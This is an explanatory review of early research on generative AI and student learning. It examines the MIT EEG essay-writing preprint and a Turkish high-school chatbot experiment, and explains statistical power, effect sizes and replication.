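# Early Studies of Generative AI and Learning, and Their Use in Education Policy

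## What the studies measure and how to tell a strong one from a weak one

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. It became widely known in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and students soon began using it for schoolwork. Since 2023, economists, psychologists, neuroscientists and education researchers have studied whether students who use such tools learn more or less. Their studies range from brain recordings of a few dozen volunteers to the exam records of tens of thousands of pupils. The studies also vary widely in quality, and people now cite them in arguments over whether schools should ban, try or buy AI.

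A recurring finding is that the same tool can raise students' homework scores and lower their exam scores. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, reported that Turkish high-school students who practised mathematics with a ChatGPT-like chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse once the researchers took the chatbot away. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary students in a Chinese county. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18%, but within six months their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. The Turkish study has passed peer review, while the Chinese one is a working paper, released before review.

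### Performance and learning

The difference in what each score measured explains most of the puzzle. A homework score earned with a chatbot open measures assisted performance, or how well a student does a task while the AI is available. An exam without the chatbot measures learning, or what the student can later do alone. Assisted performance is a sensible measure for office workers, whose goal is usually the finished report. It is less useful for algebra homework, which students do in order to learn.

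Psychologists distinguished learning from performance long before chatbots. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments in which performance during practice did not match how much was learned. In a classic experiment from 1930, rats explored a maze for ten days without a reward and seemed to make little progress. When food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that had found food there all along, which showed that they had already learned the maze. The opposite also happens, and it matters more for studies of generative AI. Conditions that make practice go smoothly can produce less lasting learning than conditions that lead to mistakes.

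*Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006) gives the clearest demonstration for schoolwork. In its second experiment, 180 undergraduates had four study periods to learn a short passage about the sun or about sea otters. One group reread the passage in every period. Another read it only in the first period and spent the other three writing down whatever they could remember, with no feedback on what they had missed. A third group did less rereading than the first and more than the second. Half of each group took a final test after five minutes and the other half after a week.

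| What students did | Times they read the passage | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week | Own forecast of recall (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four periods | 14.2 | 83% | 40% | 4.8 |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 10.3 | 78% | 56% | 4.2 |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 3.4 | 71% | 61% | 4.0 |

Students who reread the passage remembered more after five minutes but much less after a week than those who practiced recalling it. The rereaders had an advantage, because they saw the whole passage repeatedly while the others could revisit only the 70% or so that they recalled. Something in the effort of retrieval itself must have fixed the material in memory. The last column shows that the rereaders were also the most confident, though they remembered the least after a week. So testing students minutes after a lesson with AI may lead to the wrong conclusion, and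 a survey in which students say that AI helps them learn is weak evidence that it does.

Homework is largely effortful practice of this kind, though solving equations is very different from recalling facts about sea otters. Strömberg and colleagues offer the loss of that practice as an explanation for their exam results. They use the term "homework outsourcing" for when a student has the AI complete the assignment and skips the practice.

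### Cognitive offloading

Outsourcing homework is an extreme case of cognitive offloading, which Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define as any physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task. Everyday examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. Offloading to a tool usually helps while the tool is available, but people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory from the start, according to the review *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading* (2025).

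Whether offloading harms a learner depends on which work it removes. *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* (Lodge and Loble, 2026), a policy report from an Australian university, starts from the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. In the report's example, a student who lets software check grammar frees some of that capacity for working out the structure of an argument, while a student who asks for a finished essay skips the planning, recalling and arranging that the essay was meant to exercise. The example also shows why tools can't be sorted into good and bad ones, since in a grammar lesson the grammar checker does the work the student is supposed to learn.

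Students can offload work to AI to different degrees. As Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is AI making us stupid?*, a student can submit the AI's answer unread, study it, ask for an explanation, or ask only for a hint on how to begin. They expect full offloading to damage the skills that people stop practising, but they are much less sure about basic abilities such as attention and working memory, because years of research on brain-training exercises have barely managed to improve those abilities. This evidence is suggestive, but an ability that is hard to improve may still decline, and Cash and colleagues leave open what years of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, might do. An algebra test score cannot settle whether AI weakens the mind in general.

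### The comparison group

Saying that AI helped or harmed someone means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, so they need a substitute for it, and much of a study's strength depends on how good that substitute is.

Cash and colleagues cite a medical study as a sign of fading skill. In the three months before clinics introduced an AI detection tool, doctors looking for growths in the bowel found them in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the tool. The doctors may have come to rely on it, but the study compares the same clinics at two different times, so a busier season or a different mix of patients could produce the same drop.

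Comparing students who choose to use AI with students who don't has another weakness. Those who choose it may already be falling behind, or may be unusually keen, and either would affect their grades whether or not the AI had any effect. A randomized trial removes this problem by assigning AI at random, so the groups otherwise differ only by luck. Without random assignment, researchers can compare how much each group changed over the same period, as Strömberg and colleagues did. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI.

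A comparison can still be unfair when students are randomly assigned. If one group gets an AI tutor and an extra hour a week while the other gets neither, the trial measures the combined effect of the tutor and the extra time. Randomly assigning twenty classes of thirty students also provides far less information than assigning 600 students individually, because classmates share a teacher and a timetable.

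### How large is large?

Tests use different scales, so researchers usually express an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. They divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the SD. An effect of 0.2 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

An old rule of thumb calls an effect of 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, notes that the rule came from social psychology experiments done more than fifty years ago, mostly on American students. The rule is misleading for schools. Kraft (2020) collected almost 750 randomized trials of education programmes and found a median effect of only 0.10 SD. He proposed calling effects under 0.05 SD small and those over 0.20 SD large. *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (Kraft, 2023) adds that 36% of the effects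 were below 0.05 SD, so efforts to improve education often "fail to move the needle". Simpson (2023) objects in *Benchmarking a Misnomer* that the benchmarks ignore whether an effect was positive or negative and that Kraft did not sample the trials properly. The benchmarks are best treated as a rough guide to what is normal, but they are enough to make an effect of 0.8 SD look surprising.

The size of an effect also depends on which SD is used. The 20% fall in Chinese exam scores equals 1.4 SD, which is very large. But Strömberg and colleagues used the SD of students' averages over seven to nine subjects, which is smaller than the SD in a single subject because averaging evens out each student's good and bad subjects. Measured with the more common single-subject SD, the same loss of points is about 0.7 SD. That is still about seven times Kraft's median, which is a reason to examine the study's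 design closely before repeating the number.

### What eighteen people per group can show

Small studies have a problem that is easy to underestimate. Suppose a trial puts 18 people in each of two groups, the group size in a much-quoted study that recorded brain activity during essay writing with ChatGPT, and that AI really changes test scores by 0.2 SD, a respectable effect in education.

Even with perfect randomization, one group will by luck contain somewhat stronger students. The standard error expresses how far the measured difference typically strays from the truth for this reason. With 18 per group it is

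√(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 0.33 SD.

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. That requires a difference of about 1.96 standard errors, which is 0.65 SD in this trial. Because the true effect is only 0.2 SD, chance must add the other 0.45 SD, which happens in about 9% of such trials. The trial therefore has 9% power, where power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

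The other 91% of trials will report no significant effect, although there is one. The 9% that do report a significant effect are in a way worse, because they exaggerate it. Each of them that gets the direction right must report at least 0.65 SD, more than three times the true effect, and the average exaggeration is about fourfold. Roughly one significant result in eighteen will show harm where there is benefit, or the reverse. Gelman and Carlin (2014) developed this way of checking a study in *Beyond Power Calculations* and recommend it especially when a small study has produced a striking result. The assumed true effect has to come from outside the study, since the study's own estimate is what is being checked.

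A study has 80% power, the usual standard in medicine, when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. For an effect of 0.2 SD, that takes about 390 people per group. Significant results then overstate the true effect by only 12% on average. Researchers need fewer people if they measure the same people repeatedly or adjust for earlier test scores, because both shrink the standard error. Even a large sample can be too small if the true effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which attractive parents seemed to be 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters. Known influences on the sex of babies rarely exceed one or two points. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from that survey would overstate it about eightfold.

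*Power failure* (Button, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2013) stressed that low power also makes a significant finding less likely to be true. If half of 100 hypotheses are correct, studies with 80% power will confirm 40 of the correct ones and, at the 5% threshold, two or three of the false ones. Studies with 9% power will confirm only four or five of the correct ones and the same two or three false ones, so more than a third of the discoveries will be wrong. Button's team found a median power of 21% across 730 neuroscience studies, according to the research blog Replication Index.

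### Many tests, and the checks on them

The 5% threshold applies to one test. A team that runs twenty unrelated tests on data containing no effect has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result, and a team that runs a thousand should expect about fifty. *Commentary on Kosmyna* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of separate analyses in the brain-recording study at up to 1,000. Statistical corrections make the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows, and a careful paper states which correction was used and for how many tests. The neuroscientist Ashley Juavinett and the psychologist Cat Hicks, in their podcast episode *You deserve better brain research*, list a large number of pairwise comparisons among the red flags a lay reader can spot. They also advise readers to compare what researchers say with what they measured, since a paper can discuss learning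 at length without testing it.

Preregistration helps guard against selective reporting. Before collecting data, researchers deposit a dated plan stating their main outcome, sample size and analysis. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether they planned to focus on the reported outcome or chose it after seeing that the result was favorable. The plan only helps if somebody compares it with the finished paper.

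In peer review, a journal asks a few specialists to read a manuscript and recommend changes or rejection. They can catch unclear methods and conclusions that the data don't support. They seldom see the raw data or rerun the analysis, and they do not repeat the experiment. A journal article may therefore be less reliable than a preprint, though specialists have at least examined it for problems.

Replication, doing the study again with new participants, is a harder test. The largest recent attempt, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), covers 274 positive claims from 164 journal papers. New studies, most of them large enough to detect the original effect almost every time, confirmed 151 of the claims. Counted by paper, the success rate was 49%. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to one of 0.10, equivalent to a drop from about 0.5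 SD to 0.2 for two groups of equal size. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the team picked only positive results, and other definitions of success gave rates from 29% to 75%. Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026) reports that the wider programme included education. A single new study of AI in schools therefore deserves roughly even odds of replicating before one has looked at its details.

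### Other ages, other tasks, other tools

A study can pass all these checks and still involve different students, tasks or tools from those a policymaker is considering. Undergraduates at a selective university differ from twelve-year-olds, and writing a twenty-minute essay for a researcher differs from taking a year of history lessons. Results for a general-purpose chatbot, which gives direct answers and was not designed for teaching, do not carry over to an AI tutor set up to give hints and withhold solutions.

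AI tools also change while researchers are still writing up their studies. The Turkish students used GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Some findings should stay relevant longer than others. If students learned less because the chatbot gave them wrong answers, a more accurate one may fix the problem, but if they learned less because they stopped practising, it gives them even less reason to start again.

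### Main events, November 2022 to September 2026

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- January 2023: New York City's public schools block ChatGPT on their devices and networks.
- May 2023: New York City drops the block.
- July 2024: Bastani and colleagues post the Turkish school experiment as a working paper.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- May 2025: Wang and Fan publish a pooled review of studies of ChatGPT and learning, since retracted.
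- June 2025: Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues post the brain-recording study as a preprint.
- Mid-2025: The Turkish experiment appears in a peer-reviewed journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.
- June 2026: Strömberg and colleagues circulate their working paper on Chinese secondary schools.
- September 2026: School systems bring in new restrictions on students' use of AI.

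## The brain-recording study of essay writing with ChatGPT

In June 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab posted *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann et al., 2025), a 206-page preprint on brain activity during essay writing with ChatGPT. It reported that ChatGPT users had weaker connectivity between brain regions than people who wrote unaided, felt less ownership of their essays and struggled to quote them minutes later. The brain recordings made the paper famous, but its most reliable result came from a short interview question. The researchers suspected that repeated use does lasting harm, which they called "cognitive debt".

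### Fifty-four people and 180 essays

The team recruited 60 adults from five universities in the Boston area, most of them at MIT, Wellesley or Harvard. Fifty-five finished the three required sessions, and the paper covers 54 of them, in three groups of 18. Their reported ages range from 18 to 39, with a mean of 22.9 and a standard deviation of 1.69. With a standard deviation that small, nobody in the sample could have been much over 35, so 39 was probably the upper age limit for volunteers. Most participants were students in their early twenties.

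The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, balanced by age and gender. The ChatGPT group could use only GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. The search group could visit any website but no chatbot, and the team suppressed Google's AI answers. The third group wrote without any tool. In each session, participants put on a headset with 32 electrodes and chose one of three essay questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. The questions asked for opinions, such as whether having too many choices is a problem, and required no particular knowledge. Participants wrote for 20 minutes and then had a five-minute interview.

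The study lasted four months because of scheduling, but each member of the ChatGPT group spent about one hour in total writing with ChatGPT.

Eighteen people returned for an optional fourth session, in which the team swapped the tools without warning. Nine people from the ChatGPT group wrote without any tools, and nine from the no-tool group wrote with ChatGPT. Everyone picked a topic they had already written about. The search group had no fourth session.

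### Quoting and ownership

After each essay, the interviewer asked participants to quote any sentence from it without looking, and how much of the essay was their own.

| | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted correctly, session 1 | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Quoted correctly, session 2 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Quoted correctly, session 3 | 12 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
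| Claimed full ownership, session 1 | 9 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 2 | 14 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 3 | 12 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users (the often-repeated 83%) could not offer a quotation from their essays, and the other three got theirs wrong. By the second session everyone expected the question, and 14 ChatGPT users answered it correctly. The remaining gaps between groups are small enough to be due to chance. Even the larger one, 12 against 16 in the third session, has a p-value of about 0.23 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. So ChatGPT users could remember a sentence when they had a reason to. Students doing homework usually have no such reason, so the first session is more realistic.

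Reciting a sentence is a poor test of whether someone understood an essay, as Stanković and colleagues point out in their commentary. They add that ChatGPT may write more complicated sentences, which are harder to memorize, and one participant did complain that long sentences were hard to remember. The interviewers also asked participants to summarize their main arguments, which would have been a better measure of understanding, but the paper does not report the answers.

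The ownership results are less clear-cut than the abstract suggests. In the first session, the search group was less likely than the ChatGPT group to claim full ownership, although three ChatGPT users and nobody in the search group claimed no ownership. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret the ChatGPT group's answers as a weakened sense of agency. But someone who pasted half an essay and claims half of it is answering accurately. Stanković and colleagues similarly argue that the question measured who people thought had written the text.

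### The essays themselves

Two English teachers, who did not know that the study had groups, graded the essays from 0 to 5 on several criteria. Some essays struck them as "soulless" and obviously AI-written. They tended to give these essays lower marks for content and uniqueness but higher marks for language, structure and accuracy. On the question about having too many choices, they rated the ChatGPT group's essays higher for content than the no-tool group's.

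The paper's abstract lists scoring among the levels at which ChatGPT users performed worse, but the results section describes the scores topic by topic and gives no overall test of the difference between groups. The paper has better evidence that ChatGPT made the essays more alike. Within a topic, the ChatGPT essays resembled one another more than the no-tool essays did, and they named more people, places and works of art. Students using the same chatbot may well produce similar essays, but this similarity does not show that they learned less.

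### What the headset measured

EEG electrodes measure small voltages on the scalp produced by the combined activity of large numbers of neurons. Software then separates the signal into frequency bands. In this study, the delta band covered 0.1 to 4 cycles per second (Hz), theta 4 to 8, alpha 8 to 12 and beta 12 to 30.

The researchers did not report how strong these rhythms were. They reported connectivity, using a method called the dynamic directed transfer function (dDTF), which is based on prediction. If the recent signal at electrode A helps to predict the signal at electrode B, beyond what B's own past predicts, the method counts that as influence from A to B. The software first fits a model of the form

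X(t) = A₁X(t−1) + A₂X(t−2) + … + AₚX(t−p) + E(t).

Here X(t) contains the voltages at time t, the matrices A₁ to Aₚ hold the weights given to past voltages, and E(t) is the part the model fails to predict. The model usually needed five past samples, or ten milliseconds. From the weights, the software calculates how much of the signal at electrode i comes from electrode j at each frequency f. It multiplies that quantity, the directed transfer function, by the partial coherence γ², a measure of how closely two signals are related after allowing for the other electrodes:

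dDTFᵢⱼ(f) = DTFᵢⱼ(f) × γ²ᵢⱼ(f).

Influence in this sense is statistical. The skull blurs the brain's electrical activity, so two electrodes can pick up the same source and appear connected. A third region can also drive both signals, reaching one slightly earlier than the other. Partial coherence reduces this problem if the model includes all the electrodes at once. However, the paper describes fitting a separate model to each pair, and a model of only two signals cannot account for a third.

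The team analyzed the recordings in one-second windows but reported results for the slowest rhythms, "low delta", which it defined as 0.2 to 0.83 Hz. One cycle at those frequencies takes between 1.2 and 5 seconds, so no window contained a complete cycle, and it is hard to know what the low-delta results measure.

Connectivity can rise because a task is engaging, because it is unfamiliar, or because the person is struggling, so higher connectivity is not necessarily better. To find out why it rose, researchers need to compare it with a measure of what the person can do.

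### Less connectivity with ChatGPT

Most of the connections that differed significantly between the ChatGPT and no-tool groups were stronger in the no-tool group. In the delta band, 78 connections were stronger without a tool and 31 were stronger with ChatGPT. The counts were 65 and 29 in theta and 79 and 42 in alpha. One alpha connection, from the left back of the head to the right temple, averaged 0.053 in the no-tool group and 0.009 in the ChatGPT group. In the lower part of the beta band, the two groups had similar total connection strength, at 2.85 and 2.65.

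In their summary, Kosmyna and colleagues report that connectivity was up to 55% lower for ChatGPT users and 34% to 48% lower for search users than for the no-tool group. They conclude that connectivity "systematically scaled down with the amount of external support". Their detailed results don't fit that ranking consistently. When they compared the two assisted groups directly, ChatGPT users had more theta connectivity than search users (0.920 against 0.826) and almost the same alpha connectivity (0.891 against 0.901). In the delta band, the search group's total was 55% below the no-tool group's, as large a reduction as any they attribute to ChatGPT.

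In the paper, a "significant connection" is one that differed between groups. Stanković and colleagues explain that counting such connections cannot give the absolute strength of either group's activity, so these percentages do not mean that anyone's brain was 55% less active.

Some of the differences may also be false positives, because the team ran so many tests. Thirty-two electrodes form 992 directed pairs, and each set of comparisons involved up to 1,000 analyses of variance, which test for differences between averages. The team reports that it corrected p-values "when multiple comparisons were involved", using a method that limits the expected share of false discoveries. Stanković and colleagues find this too vague. The correction may have covered every test or only some follow-up comparisons, and the paper omits most of the statistics readers would need to determine which.

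If the p-values are uncorrected, chance alone would produce about fifty significant connections per band. The comparison of ChatGPT with no tool had 109 in delta, well above that number. The comparison of search with no tool had only 22 in delta and 26 in theta, so in that case the search result could easily be noise. Even 109 would not be conclusive, because neighboring electrodes record much the same activity, so false positives tend to cluster.

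The sample was small for this kind of analysis. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study with this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect with 95% power. At the usual 80% power, it would need roughly 100, still nearly twice as many as took part.

Some of the reporting is careless. The paper counts 29 theta connections for the ChatGPT group, then states that no theta connection was stronger in that group. One figure refers to people who switched from no tool to a search engine, but the study had no such group. For whether participants could offer a quotation in session 1, the published counts give an F-statistic of about 26, but the paper reports 79.98. Both values are highly significant, so this error does not affect the result's significance, but such errors make it harder to trust numbers that readers cannot recalculate.

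Even if ChatGPT users did have less connectivity, the simplest explanation is that they were doing less of the work. According to the paper, by the third session they were mostly copying and pasting with little editing. Composing a sentence involves searching for words, planning and typing, while pasting one involves reading and a few keystrokes, so the two activities would probably produce different brain recordings.

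Kosmyna and colleagues go further and link particular rhythms to particular kinds of thought, such as theta to working memory and alpha to creative thinking. Earlier research links them too, but each rhythm accompanies several mental states, so less theta is weak evidence that a person was using less working memory. Stanković and colleagues suggest shifts of attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation as other possible explanations.

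Search users reportedly had a third to a half less brain connectivity than people without a tool, yet they quoted their essays about equally well. In the first session, 15 of 18 search users succeeded, compared with 16 of 18 people without a tool. If low connectivity meant poor memory for the essay, the search group should have done worse. With only 18 people per group, the study could have missed a modest deficit, but not one similar to the ChatGPT group's.

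### From less connectivity to "cognitive debt"

Kosmyna and colleagues define cognitive debt as a condition in which repeated reliance on AI replaces the effort of independent thinking. They write that this saves effort now but later leads to less critical inquiry, less creativity and greater vulnerability to manipulation. The study did not test critical inquiry or vulnerability to manipulation, and its closest measure of creativity was the teachers' score for uniqueness.

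A cognitive debt would have to persist after a person stops using the tool. Only the fourth session, in which nine former ChatGPT users wrote without it, can provide evidence of this. Their brain connectivity was higher than the no-tool group's in its first session but lower than that group's later peaks. Kosmyna and colleagues emphasize that it fell short of those peaks, especially in the alpha and beta bands, and interpret this as a sign of under-engagement.

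This was the nine people's first unaided essay in the study, however, and the no-tool group had reached its peaks after practice. When only first unaided essays are compared, the former ChatGPT users had higher connectivity, by about 45% in the delta band. That comparison isn't fair either, because they already knew the procedure and had written about the topic before. Practice evidently matters, since the no-tool group's connectivity rose sharply between its first and second sessions. Stanković and colleagues point out that to separate practice from the effects of AI, the experiment needed people who wrote about a familiar topic with the same tool as before, and it had no such group.

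The nine people who switched to ChatGPT in session 4 had a total theta connectivity of 1.09 in that session, compared with 0.39, 0.26 and 0.13 in the ChatGPT group's three sessions. So writing with ChatGPT does not always go with low connectivity. The paper interprets their high connectivity as the effort of integrating AI suggestions with their own ideas, and the ChatGPT group's decline over time as a possible gain in efficiency. Both interpretations are reasonable, but if falling connectivity can mean growing skill, low connectivity alone can't be evidence of harm.

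The paper also contradicts itself about who could quote their essays in session 4. In the results section, seven of the nine former ChatGPT users now writing alone quoted correctly, and only one of the nine people now using ChatGPT did. The discussion section reverses the two groups' figures, giving 11% as the share of former ChatGPT users who quoted correctly and stating that removing AI "significantly impaired" them. Stanković and colleagues noticed the reversal.

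If the results section is right, people who had relied on ChatGPT remembered their writing as soon as they did it themselves, which is evidence against a lasting debt. If the discussion is right, the results section reports the finding backwards and so hides the best evidence for such a debt. The abstract agrees with the discussion, but the paper's summary of the session 4 interviews agrees with the results section, so only the underlying records can settle which is correct.

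Kosmyna and colleagues introduce the term "cognitive debt" in their discussion, citing as evidence that former ChatGPT users kept to a narrow set of ideas. They infer this from repeated phrases, including "to show" in essays on courage, "before speaking" in essays on thinking before one speaks, and "perfect society" in essays on whether a perfect society is possible. All of these closely follow the wording of the essay questions. The courage question was whether it is more courageous "to show vulnerability than it is to show strength", so anyone answering it is likely to write "to show". Each pattern also comes from very few essays, because the nine people were spread over several topics. Kosmyna and colleagues describe the finding as preliminary and call for a larger sample.

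The study's most direct evidence about learning is the quality of the essays that former ChatGPT users wrote without it. According to the paper's summary, both the teachers and an AI grader scored those essays highly. There were only nine essays, too few to prove much, and familiarity with the topics may explain the scores. But the results give no sign that three sessions with ChatGPT had made anyone a worse writer.

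### The authors' caution and the paper's status

Kosmyna and colleagues acknowledge many limits of their study. They had few participants, who came from neighboring elite universities. They tested only ChatGPT and did not separate planning an essay from writing it. EEG also cannot precisely locate activity deep in the brain, including in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. They caution that the findings may not apply to other tasks and call for long-term studies.

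The team's project website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, is more cautious than the preprint. The preprint's abstract refers to "a likely decrease in learning skills", while on the website the team calls the study preliminary and describes exploring "any potential changes in learning skills". They also warn there that the paper had not been peer reviewed when they posted it. The added caution is sensible because the study never measured learning skills before and after.

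*PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a self-reflection tool for AI users, still described the study as a preprint in September 2026. Kosmyna and colleagues list no journal version on the Media Lab's publication page. China's national preprint platform dates the study 31 December 2025, which suggests that a revised version exists, but the numbers that made the study famous come from the June version.

The commentary by Stanković and colleagues is also a preprint and deserves the same scrutiny as the study. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still cited the commentary as a preprint in November 2026. Stanković and colleagues worked from the study's published text and did not reanalyze the recordings, so they can show that the statistics are unclear but not that they are wrong. Readers can check their most damaging points, the session 4 contradiction and the search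 group's good recall, against the study's text.

The phrase "cognitive debt" has spread faster than the evidence for it. *PAUSE* uses it for reduced neural engagement and reports lingering effects when participants later wrote unaided, although the evidence from the fourth session is too weak to establish them. In software engineering, where programmers have talked about "technical debt" since 1992, some researchers use "cognitive debt" for a team's fading understanding of its own code, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). *Cognitive Debt* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the debt is a quantity that grows as people accept AI output they could not reproduce or check. These ideas may all be useful, but their shared name doesn't mean that an essay experiment with 54 people supports all of them.

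Some later descriptions of the study also get its design wrong. *Prober.ai* (2026), which presents a writing tool designed not to write for students, reports that the effect persisted when participants were told to treat ChatGPT as a "thinking partner". The experiment had no such condition, and participants could use ChatGPT however they liked. *Prober.ai* and *PAUSE* both cite the original experiment for the effect on the brain, not a replication, so their agreement adds no independent evidence.

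### What the study establishes

The quoting result from the first session is the hardest to dismiss. If the tools had made no difference, the probability that all 16 correct quotations would come from the no-tool group and none from the ChatGPT group would be below one in ten million. The result would remain significant after any correction for multiple tests, and the difference is large enough that the small sample does not undermine it.

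Half of the ChatGPT users claimed full ownership of their essays, and six described ChatGPT mainly as a language aid. If they had written most of the text themselves, at least a few should have been able to quote a sentence from it. They may have overstated how much they wrote, or the interviewers may have judged quotations strictly. The paper does not explain how the team matched quotations to essays, so in a replication, someone who doesn't know which group wrote each essay should do the matching.

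People who write a timed essay with ChatGPT, and don't expect questions about it, probably remember little of its wording. That is a real loss if the essay was meant to make the student work through its sentences. Much of the difference in recall disappeared once participants expected the question, so a teacher might restore some of that recall by announcing a short conversation about each essay. The study didn't test whether understanding improves along with recall.

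The result is also limited to using AI under time pressure. Participants had only twenty minutes to write an essay, and some said they turned to ChatGPT because they were running out of time. Jones (2025), in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, quotes the researcher Guido Makransky, who found the paper interesting but thought that students "would and should interact with AI in a different way". It is uncertain whether they would, since plenty of students also write essays against a deadline. To find out what students learn from using AI under a deadline, researchers would need to test their unaided writing before and after, but would not need to record their brain activity.

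## Randomized experiments with general-purpose chatbots

Four research teams have given a chatbot to randomly chosen people and then tested everyone without it. The chatbot group did worse on the test in three experiments and better in the fourth. All four teams used chatbots that would give a finished answer on request, so the tool alone can't explain the difference in results.

### The Turkish high school

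The Turkish experiment is the oldest of the four. Bastani and colleagues first released it as a working paper titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* and later added "Without Guardrails" to the title. The longer title is more accurate because only one of the two chatbots they tested harmed learning.

Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes from grades 9 to 11 took part. Each class had four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied. Students then worked through practice problems, and then took a closed-book exam without laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted toward students' grades.

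The groups differed only in the practice period. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had laptops with GPT Base, a chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had different hidden instructions. The school assigns students to its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to the three conditions. They left the honors classes out of their main analysis.

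GPT Base had more guidance than people often assume. It used GPT-4 with instructions to tutor the student through the problem, but also to follow the student's wishes carefully, so a student who asked for the answer usually got one.

For GPT Tutor, teachers wrote a solution to every problem and listed likely student mistakes and how to respond to them. One problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The given line has a slope of 2/3, so the answer is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. GPT Tutor had instructions to ask a student who hadn't started what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and to warn a student who gave the slope as 2. It was allowed to confirm a correct answer, but it had to ask for the student's work before helping and was never allowed to give the full solution.

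| Average score out of 100 | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Unaided exam | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Each figure in the two AI columns is the no-AI average plus the estimated effect of that chatbot. The figures reflect a 48% gain and a 17% loss for GPT Base, and a 127% gain in practice for GPT Tutor.

GPT Base lowered students' scores by 5.4 points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 10 points. This is a 17% loss, a high percentage because the no-AI group averaged only 32 points. The effect is about 0.2 SD, which is still sizable by the standards of education research.

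The team had preregistered a simpler analysis that only compares the groups' averages, which gives a loss of 3.5 points, or roughly 11%. The headline figure of 17% comes from an analysis that adjusts for factors such as students' earlier grades and allows for similarities between classmates. Variants of this adjusted analysis give losses of 4.1 to 6.9 points. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but 17% is one estimate from a fairly wide range.

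The estimate for GPT Tutor is more precise, and an exam effect much larger than 0.1 SD in either direction is unlikely. GPT Tutor more than doubled students' practice scores but had almost no effect on their exam scores.

### Why GPT Base students did worse

GPT Base may have misled students with wrong answers or let them skip the work. To find out which, Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly only 51% of the time. Most of its mistakes were in reasoning, and the rest were in arithmetic.

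GPT Base's reasoning errors lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable further effect on their exam scores, which suggests that students copied the answers without taking much in. If the errors had misled them, they should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong. The chat logs are also consistent with copying. Depending on the session, 49% to 68% of students' first messages to GPT Base either pasted in the question or asked for the answer. With GPT Tutor, the most common first message by the fourth session was an attempted solution.

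Copying is the more likely explanation for the exam loss, but the evidence is incomplete. GPT Base's arithmetic errors may have added to the loss. On problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, the estimated loss is 3.5 points with a standard error of 2.7, so the data are not enough to conclude that a flawless chatbot would have done the same harm.

This analysis also explains most of the difference between GPT Base's 48% gain in practice scores and GPT Tutor's 127% gain. On problems that GPT-4 reliably solved, GPT Base raised practice scores about as much as GPT Tutor did. GPT Tutor's advantage in practice came mainly from the solutions that teachers had typed in, so it is poor evidence that GPT Tutor taught well. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and also withheld them from students, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two protected its students. Laptops in the classroom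 were not the problem, because GPT Tutor's students had them too.

After each exam, students estimated how much they had learned and how well they had done. Students in the GPT Base group didn't think they had learned less or scored lower than the others. Those in the GPT Tutor group wrongly believed they had done better on the exam. Both groups would have given up two to four more minutes of exam time for AI help than the no-AI group. According to Knowledge at Wharton, an online publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

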